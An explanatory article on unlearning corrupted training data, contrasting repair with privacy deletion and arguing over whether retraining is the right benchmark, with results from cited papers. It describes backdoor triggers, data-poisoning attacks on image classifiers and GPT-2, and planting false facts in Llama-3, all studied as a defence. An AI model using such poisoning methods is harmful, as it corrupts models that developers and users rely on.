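# Unlearning corrupted training data, and why retraining from scratch is not its gold standard

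## Unlearning, corrupted data and the terms needed

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that chosen training samples no longer influence it. Interest in it grew mainly out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the deletion of their data, and a model can hold traces of that data long after the stored copy is erased. The same techniques can also repair a model that learned from bad data, such as samples that were mislabeled or planted by an attacker. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) named this repair task corrective unlearning in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, and stressed that developers who discover bad data in a large training set will rarely find all of it.

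### One classifier, 500 poisoned images

Suppose a developer trains an image classifier on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. An attacker has tampered with 500 of them, or 1%, the proportion that Goel and colleagues used in their main poisoning experiment. The developer learns of the tampering only after training and has people inspect a random fifth of the images. If they recognise every poisoned image they see, they will find about 100 of the 500, and the other 400 or so will remain in the data, unidentified.

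The table lists names for the parts of this case. *M*(*X*) is the model trained from scratch on a set *X*.

| Term | Notation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | *D* | all 50,000 images |
| Corrupted data: mislabelled, damaged or manipulated samples, found or not | *C* | the 500 poisoned images |
| Forget set: the corrupted samples found so far, which the developer hands to the unlearning method | *F* | the 100 that the inspection found |
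| Retain set: all other training data | *R* = *D* − *F* | 49,900 images, 400 of them poisoned |
| Discovery rate: the share of the corrupted data that is in the forget set | *d* = size of *F* ÷ size of *C* | 20% |
| Original model | *M*(*D*) | the classifier as it stands |
| Retrained model | *M*(*R*) | a new classifier from the 49,900 images |
| Clean-data model | *M*(*D* − *C*) | a new classifier from the 49,500 untouched images |

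The developer can always produce the retrained model by training again, but can't produce the clean-data model without knowing which 400 further images to leave out. Researchers can produce it in an experiment because they planted the corruption themselves. The two models are the same only when *d* is 100%. At 20%, the retrained model still learns from 400 poisoned images, which may be enough to bring the fault back.

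Privacy research has settled on comparing an unlearned model with a retrained model, which Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022) call the "gold model" in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*. The right comparison is much less obvious for corrupted data. The developer would like to match the clean-data model, but in practice no copy of it exists.

The case makes two simplifications that most of the experiments share. First, the forget set contains no false alarms, which are clean images that the inspectors mistook for poisoned ones. Goel and colleagues left false alarms, among other complications, for later work. Second, the forget set is a random sample of the corrupted data. This fits an inspection that checks images at random, but not one that catches only the most conspicuous damage.

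### Three test corruptions

Most of the experimental evidence comes from three types of artificial corruption. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) tested all three side by side in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*. The types differ in regularity, which is how much the corrupted samples share a common pattern.

In *random label swaps*, the experimenter picks training images at random and gives each a wrong label, leaving the images unchanged. A frog might be labelled a lorry and a horse a ship, with no pattern to the mistakes. Simple data-entry errors look roughly like this. An attacker with access to the labels could do the same, but Goel and colleagues cite a result that random label flips do the most damage when the attacker confines them to two classes.

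*Interclass confusion* is that more concentrated version, in which the experimenter chooses two classes and swaps the labels on half the images in each. Goel and colleagues did this with cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, which corrupts 5,000 images, and with maples and oaks in CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. It can happen innocently when the instructions to annotators don't explain how to tell two similar classes apart, so that many people make the same mistake. It can also be deliberate, when a company buys labels from outside and some of the annotators are hostile. Such attackers control the labels but not the images, and they need to corrupt more samples than poisoning requires. On CIFAR-10, Goel and colleagues had to corrupt 10% of the training data before the results were clear, compared with 1% or less for poisoning.

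The *trigger patch* changes both picture and label. Goel and colleagues took it from BadNets, an attack that Gu and colleagues published in 2019. The attacker turns 0.3% of the pixels white in the bottom right-hand corner, about three pixels in a CIFAR image, and labels every patched picture as class zero (aeroplanes, in CIFAR-10). The model learns to associate the patch with that class, so it classifies a new picture of a ship as an aeroplane if the patch is present, but still as a ship if it is not. This learned rule is called a backdoor. Ordinary testing tends to miss it because ordinary test images lack the patch. Attackers can get patched images into training data through web scraping, since whoever controls a page controls both the image and the text that becomes its label. Goel and colleagues point to earlier demonstrations in autonomous driving and on models trained on Wikipedia.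 Unlike the two label corruptions, the trigger patch comes only from an attack.

Three measurements determine whether a repair has worked. *Corrected accuracy* is accuracy on unseen inputs of the kind the corruption affects, such as new pictures with the patch or new cats and dogs. *Healed accuracy* is accuracy on the corrupted training images themselves, including those that nobody found. *Utility* is accuracy on data the corruption does not affect. All three are measured against the true labels, so a model that used to call the patched ship an aeroplane and now calls it a frog is still counted as wrong, even though its backdoor is gone.

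Schoepf and colleagues found that the first two measurements, accuracy on corrupted training images and accuracy on corrupted test images, rose and fell almost together for the trigger patch but were largely unrelated for random label swaps. This makes sense because labelling a frog as a lorry does not create a recognisable kind of new image that the model will get wrong. The damage is mostly to the model's answers about those particular training images, so healed accuracy is the more informative figure for random swaps.

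### Four ways to unlearn

The standard methods avoid a full training run by starting from the original model and adjusting its weights, the numbers that training has set.

**Fine-tuning** continues training the model on the retain set alone. It relies on catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's tendency to lose what further training leaves out. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned for 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, after training the original model for 4,000.

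**Gradient ascent** adjusts the model's weights to raise its error on the forget set, whereas ordinary training adjusts them to lower error. The method needs only the forget set, but this also means that nothing protects the model's other knowledge. A common variant therefore adds ordinary training on the retain set.

**SCRUB** comes from Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*. It uses distillation, a technique in which one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). The teacher here is a frozen copy of the original model, and the student begins as an identical copy. Training then pushes the student's outputs away from the teacher's on the forget set and holds them close on the retain set. If *d*(*x*) is the distance between the two models' predicted probabilities for an image *x* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to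 be exact), the student minimises

α · (average of *d*(*x*) over *R*) + γ · (average classification error over *R*) − (average of *d*(*x*) over *F*)

where the classification error is the usual cross-entropy loss, and α and γ set the balance between the terms. Kurmanji and colleagues first tried the last term alone and found that it also damaged performance on the retain set. With all three terms at once the training oscillated, so SCRUB alternates between passes over the forget set and passes over the retain set, and finishes with a few extra passes over the latter.

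**Bad Teacher**, the method of Chundawat and colleagues, trains a student model with two teachers. The student imitates the original model on the retain set and an untrained network with random weights on the forget set, so its answers on the forget set drift towards noise. Chundawat and colleagues wanted random answers rather than consistently wrong ones because a model that is always wrong about exactly the deleted samples reveals that they were deleted. This matters for privacy, but for a mislabelled picture of a cat, a random answer is hardly better than the wrong one. The method is still used as a baseline. *RULER* (2026), a paper on verifying unlearning, tests an adapted version on tabular records.

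Kurmanji and colleagues compared these approaches on a small case of interclass confusion with complete discovery. They took 500 training images in five classes, swapped the labels of 50 images from one class with 50 from another, and put all 100 in the forget set. The original model misclassified 56% of unseen images from the two classes, and retraining without the 100 images reduced this to 24%. Fine-tuning barely helped (52%). Gradient ascent with added training on the retain set reduced the error to 47.5%, and Bad Teacher to 47.3%. SCRUB reduced it to 19%, apparently better than retraining, but with a second network architecture SCRUB's error was 26% and retraining's was 19%. With so few images and three runs per method, it is safest to treat the two as roughly equal. Bad Teacher's result may also understate the method, because the testers had no published code and wrote their own version.

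### Where the term comes from

Kurmanji and colleagues credit the word "unlearning" to Cao and Yang's 2015 paper, *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. The idea already included corrupted data. Cao and Yang gave three reasons why a system might have to forget, which were privacy, security and usability. The security concern was that attackers could pollute training data, for instance by signing up as crowd workers and marking harmless emails as spam. They cite a case in which 3% mislabelled data noticeably weakened a detector. The usability concern included plain errors. For example, a friend borrowed a laptop from a member of their laboratory and searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the owner's phone kept delivering news about the show even after he deleted the search. Cao and Yang attacked three of the four systems they studied by polluting the training data, and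 the other through a privacy leak.

Their method suited learning algorithms that use the training data only through sums. A simple spam filter, for example, may need only a count of how many spam messages contain each word. To forget a message, one subtracts it from the counts and recomputes the filter. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, unlearning took about a second, while retraining took more than a day, and it produced exactly the model that retraining would have. Deep neural networks need the rougher methods above because it is very hard to trace how any one sample affected their weights.

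Cao and Yang also defined a standard for judging unlearning. They called it complete when the unlearned system and a retrained system give the same prediction for every possible input, and in practice they measured the share of test inputs on which the two agree. They acknowledged that this does not measure accuracy, so a mistake that both systems make does not count against completeness. The standard was reasonable on their assumption that the operator has already identified the polluted data, because the retrained model is then the clean-data model. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026), a paper on the side effects of unlearning, still assesses its method by how well it approximates retraining. But if 400 poisoned images remain in the retain set, a classifier that labels every patched ship an aeroplane would pass Cao and Yang's test, provided that the retrained classifier does the same.

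## How removing corrupted data differs from removing private data

Cao and Yang's test suits deletion on request better than repair. Suppose someone asks a company to remove their photographs from a face classifier's training data. The company can look up which photographs are theirs, and these are usually sound training data with correct labels. The person has a right to withdraw them, and the company has complied if its model is effectively the same as one trained without them.

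However, retraining twice on the same data gives two slightly different classifiers, because the starting weights and the order of the images change from run to run. Since there is no single model to compare against, privacy researchers compare the probability distribution of models that unlearning could produce with the distribution of models that retraining could produce. If nobody can tell the distributions apart, the method achieves *retrain indistinguishability*.

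### The formal definition

Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, use a definition that borrows from differential privacy, a standard for releasing results computed from personal data without revealing whether any one person's record was included. Let *U*(*M*(*D*), *F*, *D*) be the model that an unlearning method *U* makes from the original model, the forget set and the training data. The method is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set *W* of possible models,

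Pr[*M*(*R*) ∈ *W*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*U*(*M*(*D*), *F*, *D*) ∈ *W*] + δ

Pr[*U*(*M*(*D*), *F*, *D*) ∈ *W*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*R*) ∈ *W*] + δ

Pr is the probability over the random choices in training and unlearning. *W* can stand for any property a model might have, such as "gives this photograph the label *cat* with over 90% confidence". The number ε limits how much more likely a property can be under one procedure than under the other. At ε = 0.1, for example, e^ε is about 1.105, so the probabilities can differ by about 10%. The number δ is a small amount by which a probability may exceed that limit. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical, which is called exact unlearning.

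The same ε and δ limit how well anyone can guess whether a model came from unlearning or from retraining. If a guesser mistakes a share *p* of unlearned models for retrained ones and a share *q* of retrained models for unlearned ones, then *p* + e^ε · *q* and *q* + e^ε · *p* must both be at least 1 − δ. When ε and δ are zero, the guesser does no better than a coin toss. When ε = 1 and δ is negligible, a guesser with equal error rates is still wrong at least 27% of the time.

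Like Cao and Yang's test, the definition ignores the true labels, so a successful repair can fail it. Let *W* be the set of models with a backdoor, and suppose the 400 missed images put a backdoor in every retrained model. An unlearning method that removed the backdoor would then violate the definition as badly as possible, because every retrained model would be in *W* and no unlearned model would be.

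### Membership inference

Nobody can check every possible *W* for a neural network, so researchers usually attack the unlearned model instead. A *membership inference attack* tries to determine whether a particular sample was in a model's training data. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the version for unlearning as a game. A challenger trains a model, unlearns a forget set, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a sample from the forget set or one the model never saw. The attacker examines the unlearned model and guesses which kind of sample it received. If the attacker can't guess correctly more than half the time, the forgotten samples look like unseen ones.

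A weak attack can fail even when the unlearning is poor. Many papers apply one rule to all samples, for instance that a low error means the model trained on the sample. Hayes and colleagues built a separate rule for each sample by comparing models that had unlearned it with models that had never seen it. This attack was much stronger. On both an image classifier and a language model, it showed that several methods gave less protection than earlier evaluations had reported, or none.

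Triantafillou and colleagues used a related test to score a public competition in 2023. Nearly 1,200 teams tried to remove some users' photographs from a model that predicts age from faces. For each photograph in the forget set, the organizers compared the confidence of many unlearned models with that of many retrained ones, and kept the attack that best separated the two groups. They multiplied the resulting forgetting score by the unlearned model's accuracy relative to retraining, and required entries to run in roughly a fifth of the time retraining takes.

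Deletion can also affect people who did not ask for it. Hayes and colleagues found that two leading unlearning methods made more than half of the remaining training samples easier to identify. Retraining can do this too. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) ran an existing attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The attack identified 80% of the retained images as training data before the deletion and 91% after retraining without the forget set. These percentages don't count false alarms on unseen images, so they don't prove on their own that the attack became more accurate. But Fu and colleagues also built an attack that compares the models before and after unlearning, and it sorted samples into forgotten, retained and unseen more accurately than the attacks they compared it with. So a company that publishes both versions of its model may reveal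 whose data it deleted.

Both kinds of evaluation take a lot of computation and require the original training set-up, which an outside auditor may not have. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that takes less computation. It splits the forget set into two halves and measures the statistical dependence between the model's outputs on each, which tends to be higher for samples that the model trained on together. On CIFAR-10, with groups of at least 1,000 images, the check distinguished training data from other data almost perfectly for one network architecture (F1 scores of 0.95 to 1, where 1 is perfect) but only moderately for another (0.66 to 0.82).

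Zhang and colleagues present their check as useful for removing backdoors as well as for privacy. It tests whether the known poisoned images still look like training data. But a developer repairing a backdoor needs to know whether the model gives correct answers when the trigger appears, and the check doesn't measure that.

### Where the two tasks differ

Goel and colleagues trace most of the differences to the data themselves. Private data are sensitive but untampered, so deleting them removes true information that the model could use. That deletion succeeds once the data's influence is gone, even if the model gets worse. The model learned something false from corrupted data, and the purpose of removing them is to improve its answers.

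Theoretical work on privacy treats lost accuracy as a consequence of deletion. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) studies "deletion capacity", the largest number of samples that a method can unlearn before the model's expected error on new data rises by more than a set amount. Such a limit would be odd for corrupted data, because removing each mislabelled cat image should, if anything, improve the model's answers about cats. Goel and colleagues suggest that cleaner internal representations may also raise accuracy on unrelated images. A drop in accuracy after a repair is therefore a warning sign, though the cause might be a clumsy method rather than the removal itself.

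The two cases also differ in who specifies the forget set. In privacy cases, users do so through their requests, so the set is complete by definition. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for such precisely specified sets. With corrupted data, the developer specifies the set, and it is usually incomplete. Goel and colleagues describe privacy unlearning as mainly a computational problem, because the right method is known but takes a lot of computation. When the forget set misses corrupted samples, the problem is also statistical, because the developer has to infer from a few examples how the missed ones affected the model.

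Finally, removing corrupted data doesn't require hiding that it was used. A company deleting a patient's scan may need to prevent outsiders from learning that the scan was ever in the training set. Goel and colleagues note that this requires either a mathematical guarantee or good results against privacy attacks, and that guarantees tend to reduce accuracy further because they are looser than the protection actually achieved. An attacker's poisoned images don't need this protection. The developer could publish all 100 that the inspection found, and it wouldn't matter if the model's outputs still revealed that it had trained on them, provided it classified them correctly.

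Secrecy would still matter if the corrupted samples were also personal, but that is a separate obligation. A developer without that obligation can use methods that a privacy audit would reject, such as keeping a mislabelled image, correcting its label and training on it again.

### One photograph under both goals

A photograph of a cat in the CIFAR-10 training set might be so dark and cluttered that a classifier that had never seen it would assign roughly equal probability to each of the ten classes.

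Suppose first that the label is correct and the owner asks for the photograph to be deleted. A model retrained without the photograph would classify it with low confidence, so the unlearned model should too. Randomising the answer works here, whereas a confident "cat" would suggest that the photograph still influences the model.

Now suppose instead that an annotator labelled the same photograph "dog", and the developer wants to repair the damage. The model should answer "cat" as confidently as possible. Randomising its answer would remove the false label without restoring the true one, since an even spread over ten classes gives "cat" only a 10% chance. A confident "cat" would have been a sign of failed deletion in the privacy case, but here it is a success, at least as measured by healed accuracy. Even a clean-data model might get this photograph wrong, because it would never have trained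 on it.

The two goals diverge this sharply only when the photograph is hard to classify. On a clear picture of a cat, a retrained model would probably answer "cat" too, so the kind of random answer Bad Teacher is designed to produce would suit neither purpose.

### Separate measures for bias, confusion and privacy

Kurmanji and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that what counts as forgetting depends on the application. They separated three cases and gave each its own measure:

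| Purpose | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Removing biases | Make as many errors as possible on the forget set, judged by the labels it was trained on, because those labels reflect unwanted behaviour |
| Resolving confusion | Stop mistaking two classes for each other after some of their labels were wrong |
| Protecting user privacy | Make about as many errors on the forget set as a retrained model would |

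The first and third measures conflict because an unusually high error on a deleted photograph can reveal that it was deleted. Kurmanji and colleagues showed this by using SCRUB to delete 100 CIFAR-10 images of a single class, then running a simple membership inference attack, for which 50% accuracy would mean perfect protection. The attack was right 54% of the time against a retrained model, 65% against the original model, and 78% against the model produced by SCRUB, so the deleted images were easier to identify after SCRUB than before it.

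Their remedy was to stop the forgetting earlier. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that it is hard to know when to stop, because the natural target is the error of a retrained model and the method exists to avoid retraining. Kurmanji and colleagues save a copy of the model after each pass through the data. When SCRUB finishes, they measure the final model's error on held-out images of the same kind as the forget set, then return to the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure. This "rewinding" cut the attack's accuracy from 78% to 59%. With a second network architecture, plain SCRUB already held the attack to 54% and rewinding changed nothing, so maximal forgetting doesn't always expose the data.

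The measure for biases has a weakness when the aim is repair, because any answer other than the old one improves the score. The measure for confusion is closer to a measure of corrected accuracy.

### Forgetting false facts without recovering true ones

Removing a false answer does not necessarily restore the true one. The difference is easiest to see in a language model, because it has usually learned the true answer before being trained on the false one. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in *RESTOR* using Llama-3 8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. They collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, such as where Nelson Mandela was born, and the model correctly answered about 66% of the questions about these facts.

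Rezaei and colleagues then replaced many of the facts with plausible false ones, such as the United States as Mandela's birthplace. They used GPT-4 to turn the false facts into 3,000 short passages, each with five false statements about one person, so that every false fact appeared about 60 times. They trained Llama-3 further on these passages. They made six versions of the corrupted data, with increasing amounts of true but unrelated material, such as facts about countries, mixed into the passages. To their surprise, the extra material made the corruption more effective. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points without it and by 21 points with the most.

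The experiments used three unlearning methods, each combined with ordinary training on general web text to protect the model's other abilities. None of the methods had access to the true facts.

- **Gradient ascent** made the words of the false passages less probable.
- **KL divergence** pushed the model's next-word predictions on those passages away from the corrupted model's, much as SCRUB does with images.
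- **Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** treated each word of the false passages as a bad answer. If *r* is the word's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the corrupted one, NPO minimises the average of (2/β) · log(1 + *r*^β), where β is a positive setting.

NPO pushes down a word's log-probability with a strength proportional to *r*^β / (1 + *r*^β), which approaches zero as the word becomes improbable. Under plain gradient ascent, this push never weakens, so the method can keep disturbing the model long after the false answer has gone. This may partly explain the different results below, which give the percentage of questions answered correctly. The uncorrupted model scored 65.8%.

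| Unrelated material in the passages | Corrupted | Gradient ascent | KL divergence | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 49.3 | 62.1 | 63.1 |
| Level 1 | 50.7 | 42.2 | 45.2 | 64.9 |
| Level 2 | 49.4 | 32.7 | 41.8 | 62.8 |
| Level 3 | 50.4 | 34.9 | 47.5 | 64.0 |
| Level 4 | 45.7 | 35.3 | 42.0 | 63.4 |
| Level 5 | 44.5 | 38.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 |

Gradient ascent made the corrupted model worse in every version. KL divergence mostly did slightly worse than doing nothing. NPO came within about three points of the original accuracy each time.

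A test of forgetting alone would have missed most of this. At level 4, Rezaei and colleagues looked at the questions that the original model answered correctly and the corrupted model got wrong. Gradient ascent changed the corrupted model's answer in 88% of these cases, not much less often than NPO at 94%, but it restored the correct answer in only 21%, compared with 73% for NPO. In 66% of cases, gradient ascent replaced one wrong answer with another. KL divergence was in between, with 39% restored and 50% newly wrong. Gradient ascent also lost 32% of the correct answers that had survived the corruption, while NPO lost under 4%.

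The contents of the forget set also affected recovery. When Rezaei and colleagues used passages containing only the false statements, accuracy with KL divergence rose from 45% to 61% at level 1 and from 45% to 59% at level 5. Gradient ascent also improved but stayed far below the original accuracy, and NPO did slightly worse than before. Recovery was more common for facts the original model knew well, such as people's citizenship, than for causes of death or awards, where it had been unreliable from the start.

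No method repaired a messier kind of corruption. Rezaei and colleagues replaced common names in passages from Wikipedia articles with those of five of the famous people, so a statement about some "John" might now be about Nelson Mandela. Accuracy on questions about the five fell from 67% to 31%. After unlearning, it was 32% with gradient ascent, 28% with KL divergence and 31% with NPO.

NPO's success shows that recovery is possible under favourable conditions. In the main experiments, the methods received all the corrupted passages. The model had also learned the true facts before the false ones, so it had an earlier state to return to. A classifier that trains on correct and mislabelled images together from the beginning has no such state, and may have to learn the right answer for the first time.

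### Records that are both private and wrong

The two goals can apply to the same record. Suppose a hospital's training data include a scan that shows a tumour but is labelled "healthy", and the patient asks the hospital to delete it. If this is the only bad record, retraining without it achieves both goals, because the retrained model is also the clean-data model. Rezaei and colleagues think their own test also suits ideal privacy deletion, because in both cases the model should behave as if it had never seen the data.

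Because of the patient's request, the hospital can't correct the label and train on the scan again, though that might be the most direct way to teach the model what such a tumour looks like. The model would have to learn this from other patients' scans.

The goals differ more if the same clinic mislabelled hundreds of scans. Removing the influence of this one scan meets the patient's request but does little to repair the model. The request may even make the repair harder. If it covers the stored copy as well as the model, the hospital loses one of its few known examples of the error, which it might have used to find the rest.

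## The case for retraining as the standard

Retraining has a strong claim to be the standard for repairs as well as for privacy. When the developer has found every corrupted sample, retraining without them produces the clean-data model, which is what a repair should imitate. Yoon and colleagues argue more generally that, without a retrained model to compare against, it is too easy to mistake a change in a model's answers for the removal of what it learned.

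### Suppressed answers

Researchers often test whether a language model has forgotten a text by asking questions about it and measuring how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones. Less overlap counts as better forgetting, so a model that replies "I don't know" to everything gets a perfect score. A model that had never seen the text would usually score worse, because it would get some answers partly right from other sources.

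The refusal may also be shallow. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which supposedly forgotten content came back after a paraphrased question, a little further training, or compression of the model's weights. They approve of the TOFU benchmark, which compares the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models give to correct and incorrect answers. But several later papers used TOFU without the retrained model and went back to counting failed answers.

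The problem is worse when a model has learned a general skill from the forget set. Suppose a company trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to unlearn it. The model might refuse the original problems but remain better at mathematics in general. Measuring how much of that skill came from the data requires a model trained without it. Yoon and colleagues put poisoning in the same category, because an attacker wants the model to learn a behaviour from the poisoned samples and doesn't care whether it remembers them.

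Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, found a similar gap in image classifiers. They removed one class from a CIFAR-10 classifier and compared the results with ten models retrained without that class. They compared both accuracy and the models' internal features just before the output layer. Their similarity score is 1 if two models group the images the same way, and near 0 if the groupings are unrelated.

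| Model | Accuracy on the removed class | Accuracy on the other classes | Similarity to retrained models on the removed class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.58 |
| A further retrained model | 0% | 98.7% | 0.80 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 0.52 |
| Amnesiac (trains on random labels for the forget set) | 0% | 97.9% | 0.09 |
| Selective synaptic dampening (shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set) | 0% | 97.4% | 0.60 |

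All three unlearning methods score about as well as retraining on accuracy, but SCRUB and Amnesiac left the model's features less like a retrained model's than they were before unlearning.

Yong and colleagues worked with correctly labelled images and offer the comparison with retraining as a diagnostic, not as a condition that all unlearning must meet. When the goal is to repair a model, unusual internal features matter only if they eventually affect its answers, which might happen if the developer trains it further. When Yong and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on a few images of the removed class, the mismatch with retraining was associated with faster recovery of the class.

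### Repair as a separate problem

Yoon and colleagues write that if a capability is present in the retrained model, unlearning should not suppress it. They don't discuss forget sets that miss some of the corrupted data, but by their rule, a correctly unlearned model should keep any backdoor that comes from the 400 missed images, because nobody asked to remove those images.

That would be terrible advice for the developer, but it is consistent. Yoon and colleagues answer a similar objection about deleted text. A retrained model may still reproduce a deleted fact because the fact appears elsewhere in the training data, and they don't count this as a failure of unlearning. An operator who wants the model to withhold the fact anyway has a different objective, which needs its own name and baseline. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants the backdoor gone, regardless of which images caused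 it, is asking for something other than unlearning, so retraining's failure to remove the backdoor is not a counterexample to the definition.

I think this defence of the definition works, but it leaves the developer with nothing to measure a repair against.

Some researchers who repair backdoors accept the distinction. Yu (2026), in *InstantForget*, separates removing a trigger's effect from deleting data, and proposes a method that doesn't change the model's weights. While the model is running, the method checks whether an input's internal features look unusual and, if they do, replaces them with the average features of clean images from outside the attacker's target class. Across four kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10, this cut the share of triggered images that received the attacker's label to 7% on average.

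Yu warns that a low success rate for the attacker can be misleading, because a method could reach zero by making the model unable to recognise the target class. InstantForget has a related weakness: at the setting Yu chose, all flagged images get the same replacement features and therefore the same answer. If the triggered images are spread evenly over the nine other classes, that answer is right for at most one in nine of them. The method also aims to flag about 10% of ordinary images, and these get the same answer too. A model trained on clean data would normally call a patched ship a ship, so where one is available, it is a much more demanding standard than the attacker's success rate.

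### Removing poison when every sample is known

The best experimental evidence for retraining comes from Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They gave eight unlearning methods all of the poisoned samples and allowed each method up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. They tested the methods on a ResNet-18 image classifier with the CIFAR-10 dataset, and on a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 language model with 25,000 film reviews.

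They tried four attacks. In the three that work on images, the attacker alters some training images slightly and leaves their labels alone:

- Indiscriminate poisoning lowers accuracy across the board. The attacker chooses a bad set of weights and then alters images so that the training gradient almost vanishes there. If training reaches those weights, it has little reason to move away.
- Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify a few chosen test images. The attacker alters training images so that learning from them moves the weights in nearly the same direction as learning the wrong label for the target would.
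- A text backdoor makes GPT-2 give a chosen verdict on any review that contains a particular word, such as "Disney".
- Gaussian poisoning adds faint random noise to training samples. The noise does almost no harm, but the experimenters know exactly what they added and can look for traces of it in the model.

For indiscriminate poisoning, the table gives accuracy on ordinary test images after ten epochs (passes through the data) of unlearning. Retraining without the poisoned images reached 89.24%.

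| Treatment | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
| Fine-tuning the last layers only | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
| Retraining the last layers only | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 10% | 10% |

No method matched retraining, and several did more damage than the poison. Gradient ascent left the model no more accurate than random guessing among ten classes. But the paper's title is harsher than its results justify. With 1,250 poisoned images, fine-tuning recovered 87% of the accuracy that retraining recovered. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB "completely fails" against this attack, but it recovered between half and three quarters as much accuracy as retraining.

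The other attacks strengthen the case against the methods that need less compute than retraining. Fine-tuning, the best method in the table, generally failed against targeted and Gaussian poisoning, even though the model's ordinary accuracy stayed close to that of a retrained model. Gradient ascent reduced the effects of both attacks on the image classifier but not on GPT-2. A developer often won't know which attack produced the poisoned samples, so relying on a method that works against only one is risky. Retraining doesn't depend on the type of attack, because the new model isn't trained on the poisoned samples.

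The Gaussian attack also exposed failures that a standard membership inference attack missed. For each poisoned image, Pawelczyk and colleagues calculated which small changes to the original pixels would most increase the model's error, and measured how closely these changes matched the noise they added. If the model has never learned from the noise, any match should be random. Most of the eight methods looked successful under the standard attack, but the Gaussian attack detected traces of the noise after all eight.

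Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why poisoned data are hard to remove. One is that they move the model's weights further than ordinary data do, so undoing their effect takes more steps than a small compute budget allows. To test this, they trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) on the features of a ResNet-18. Removing poisoned samples required a much larger change in the classifier's weights than removing random clean samples.

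The other reason is that training on clean data may not move the weights in the right direction at all. This is easiest to see in linear regression, where a model with weights *w* predicts *w* · *x* for a sample *x* whose true value is *y*. The gradient of the squared error is

2(*w* · *x* − *y*) *x*

so each training step changes *w* by a multiple of *x*. If poison has shifted *w* in a direction at right angles to every clean sample, no amount of training on clean samples will shift it back. Retraining avoids the problem by starting from weights that the poison never touched. In their own linear regression, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that the gradient from clean data was indeed almost at right angles to the change needed. Deep networks are not linear, so this is only a partial explanation of the main results. It does suggest that an unlearning method has to use the poisoned samples themselves,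 which makes missing some of them more serious.

### Using retraining to check the forget set

Unlike an experimenter who plants poison in the training data, a developer working with messy human labels doesn't know in advance whether the forget set is harmful. Retraining can also help the developer find out.

Vedernikov (2026), in *Not Every Subject Should Stay*, studied models that judge from video how engaged a person is. The labels are subjective, and all the clips of one person may share the same problem, such as a badly placed camera or an expression that annotators misread. Vedernikov therefore removed all of a person's clips together. He trained a model on everyone, ranked the people by the model's average error on their clips, and put the one, three or five people with the highest error in the forget set. He then compared the original model, an unlearned model, and an "oracle" retrained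 without those people.

His unlearning method adjusts only the final layers. It raises the error on the removed people's clips, keeps the error on everyone else's low, and penalises large departures from the original model. The table shows accuracy on two datasets, EngageNet and DAiSEE.

| People removed | EngageNet, unlearned | EngageNet, retrained | DAiSEE, unlearned | DAiSEE, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
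| None (original model) | 68.91% | 68.91% | 64.74% | 64.74% |
| 1 | 69.75% | 69.93% | 65.30% | 65.53% |
| 3 | 70.49% | 70.68% | 66.09% | 66.20% |
| 5 | 70.12% | 70.40% | 65.86% | 65.98% |

With three people's clips removed, unlearning achieved about 90% of the retrained model's improvement for roughly a quarter of the computation. Brief fine-tuning on everyone else's clips achieved 37% of that improvement on EngageNet and 23% on DAiSEE.

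Retraining also tests whether the removed people's clips were harming the model. If a model trained from scratch does better without them, that is much stronger evidence of harm than a high error or an improvement after unlearning. A high error may mean only that someone is hard to read, not that their labels are wrong, and the improvement could come from the extra training on everyone else. Vedernikov suggests that the smaller gain from removing five people means the larger forget set included useful data.

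The differences are too small to support much of this. He measured accuracy on EngageNet's validation set, which has 1,071 clips. Retraining without three people corrected a net 19 of them, and the drop in accuracy from removing three people to removing five came from three clips. The validation labels are also as subjective as the training labels, so "harmful" only means that the person's clips made the model agree less with the annotators of other people's clips. The check is sound, but it needs more data and repeated training runs.

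### Mislabelled images

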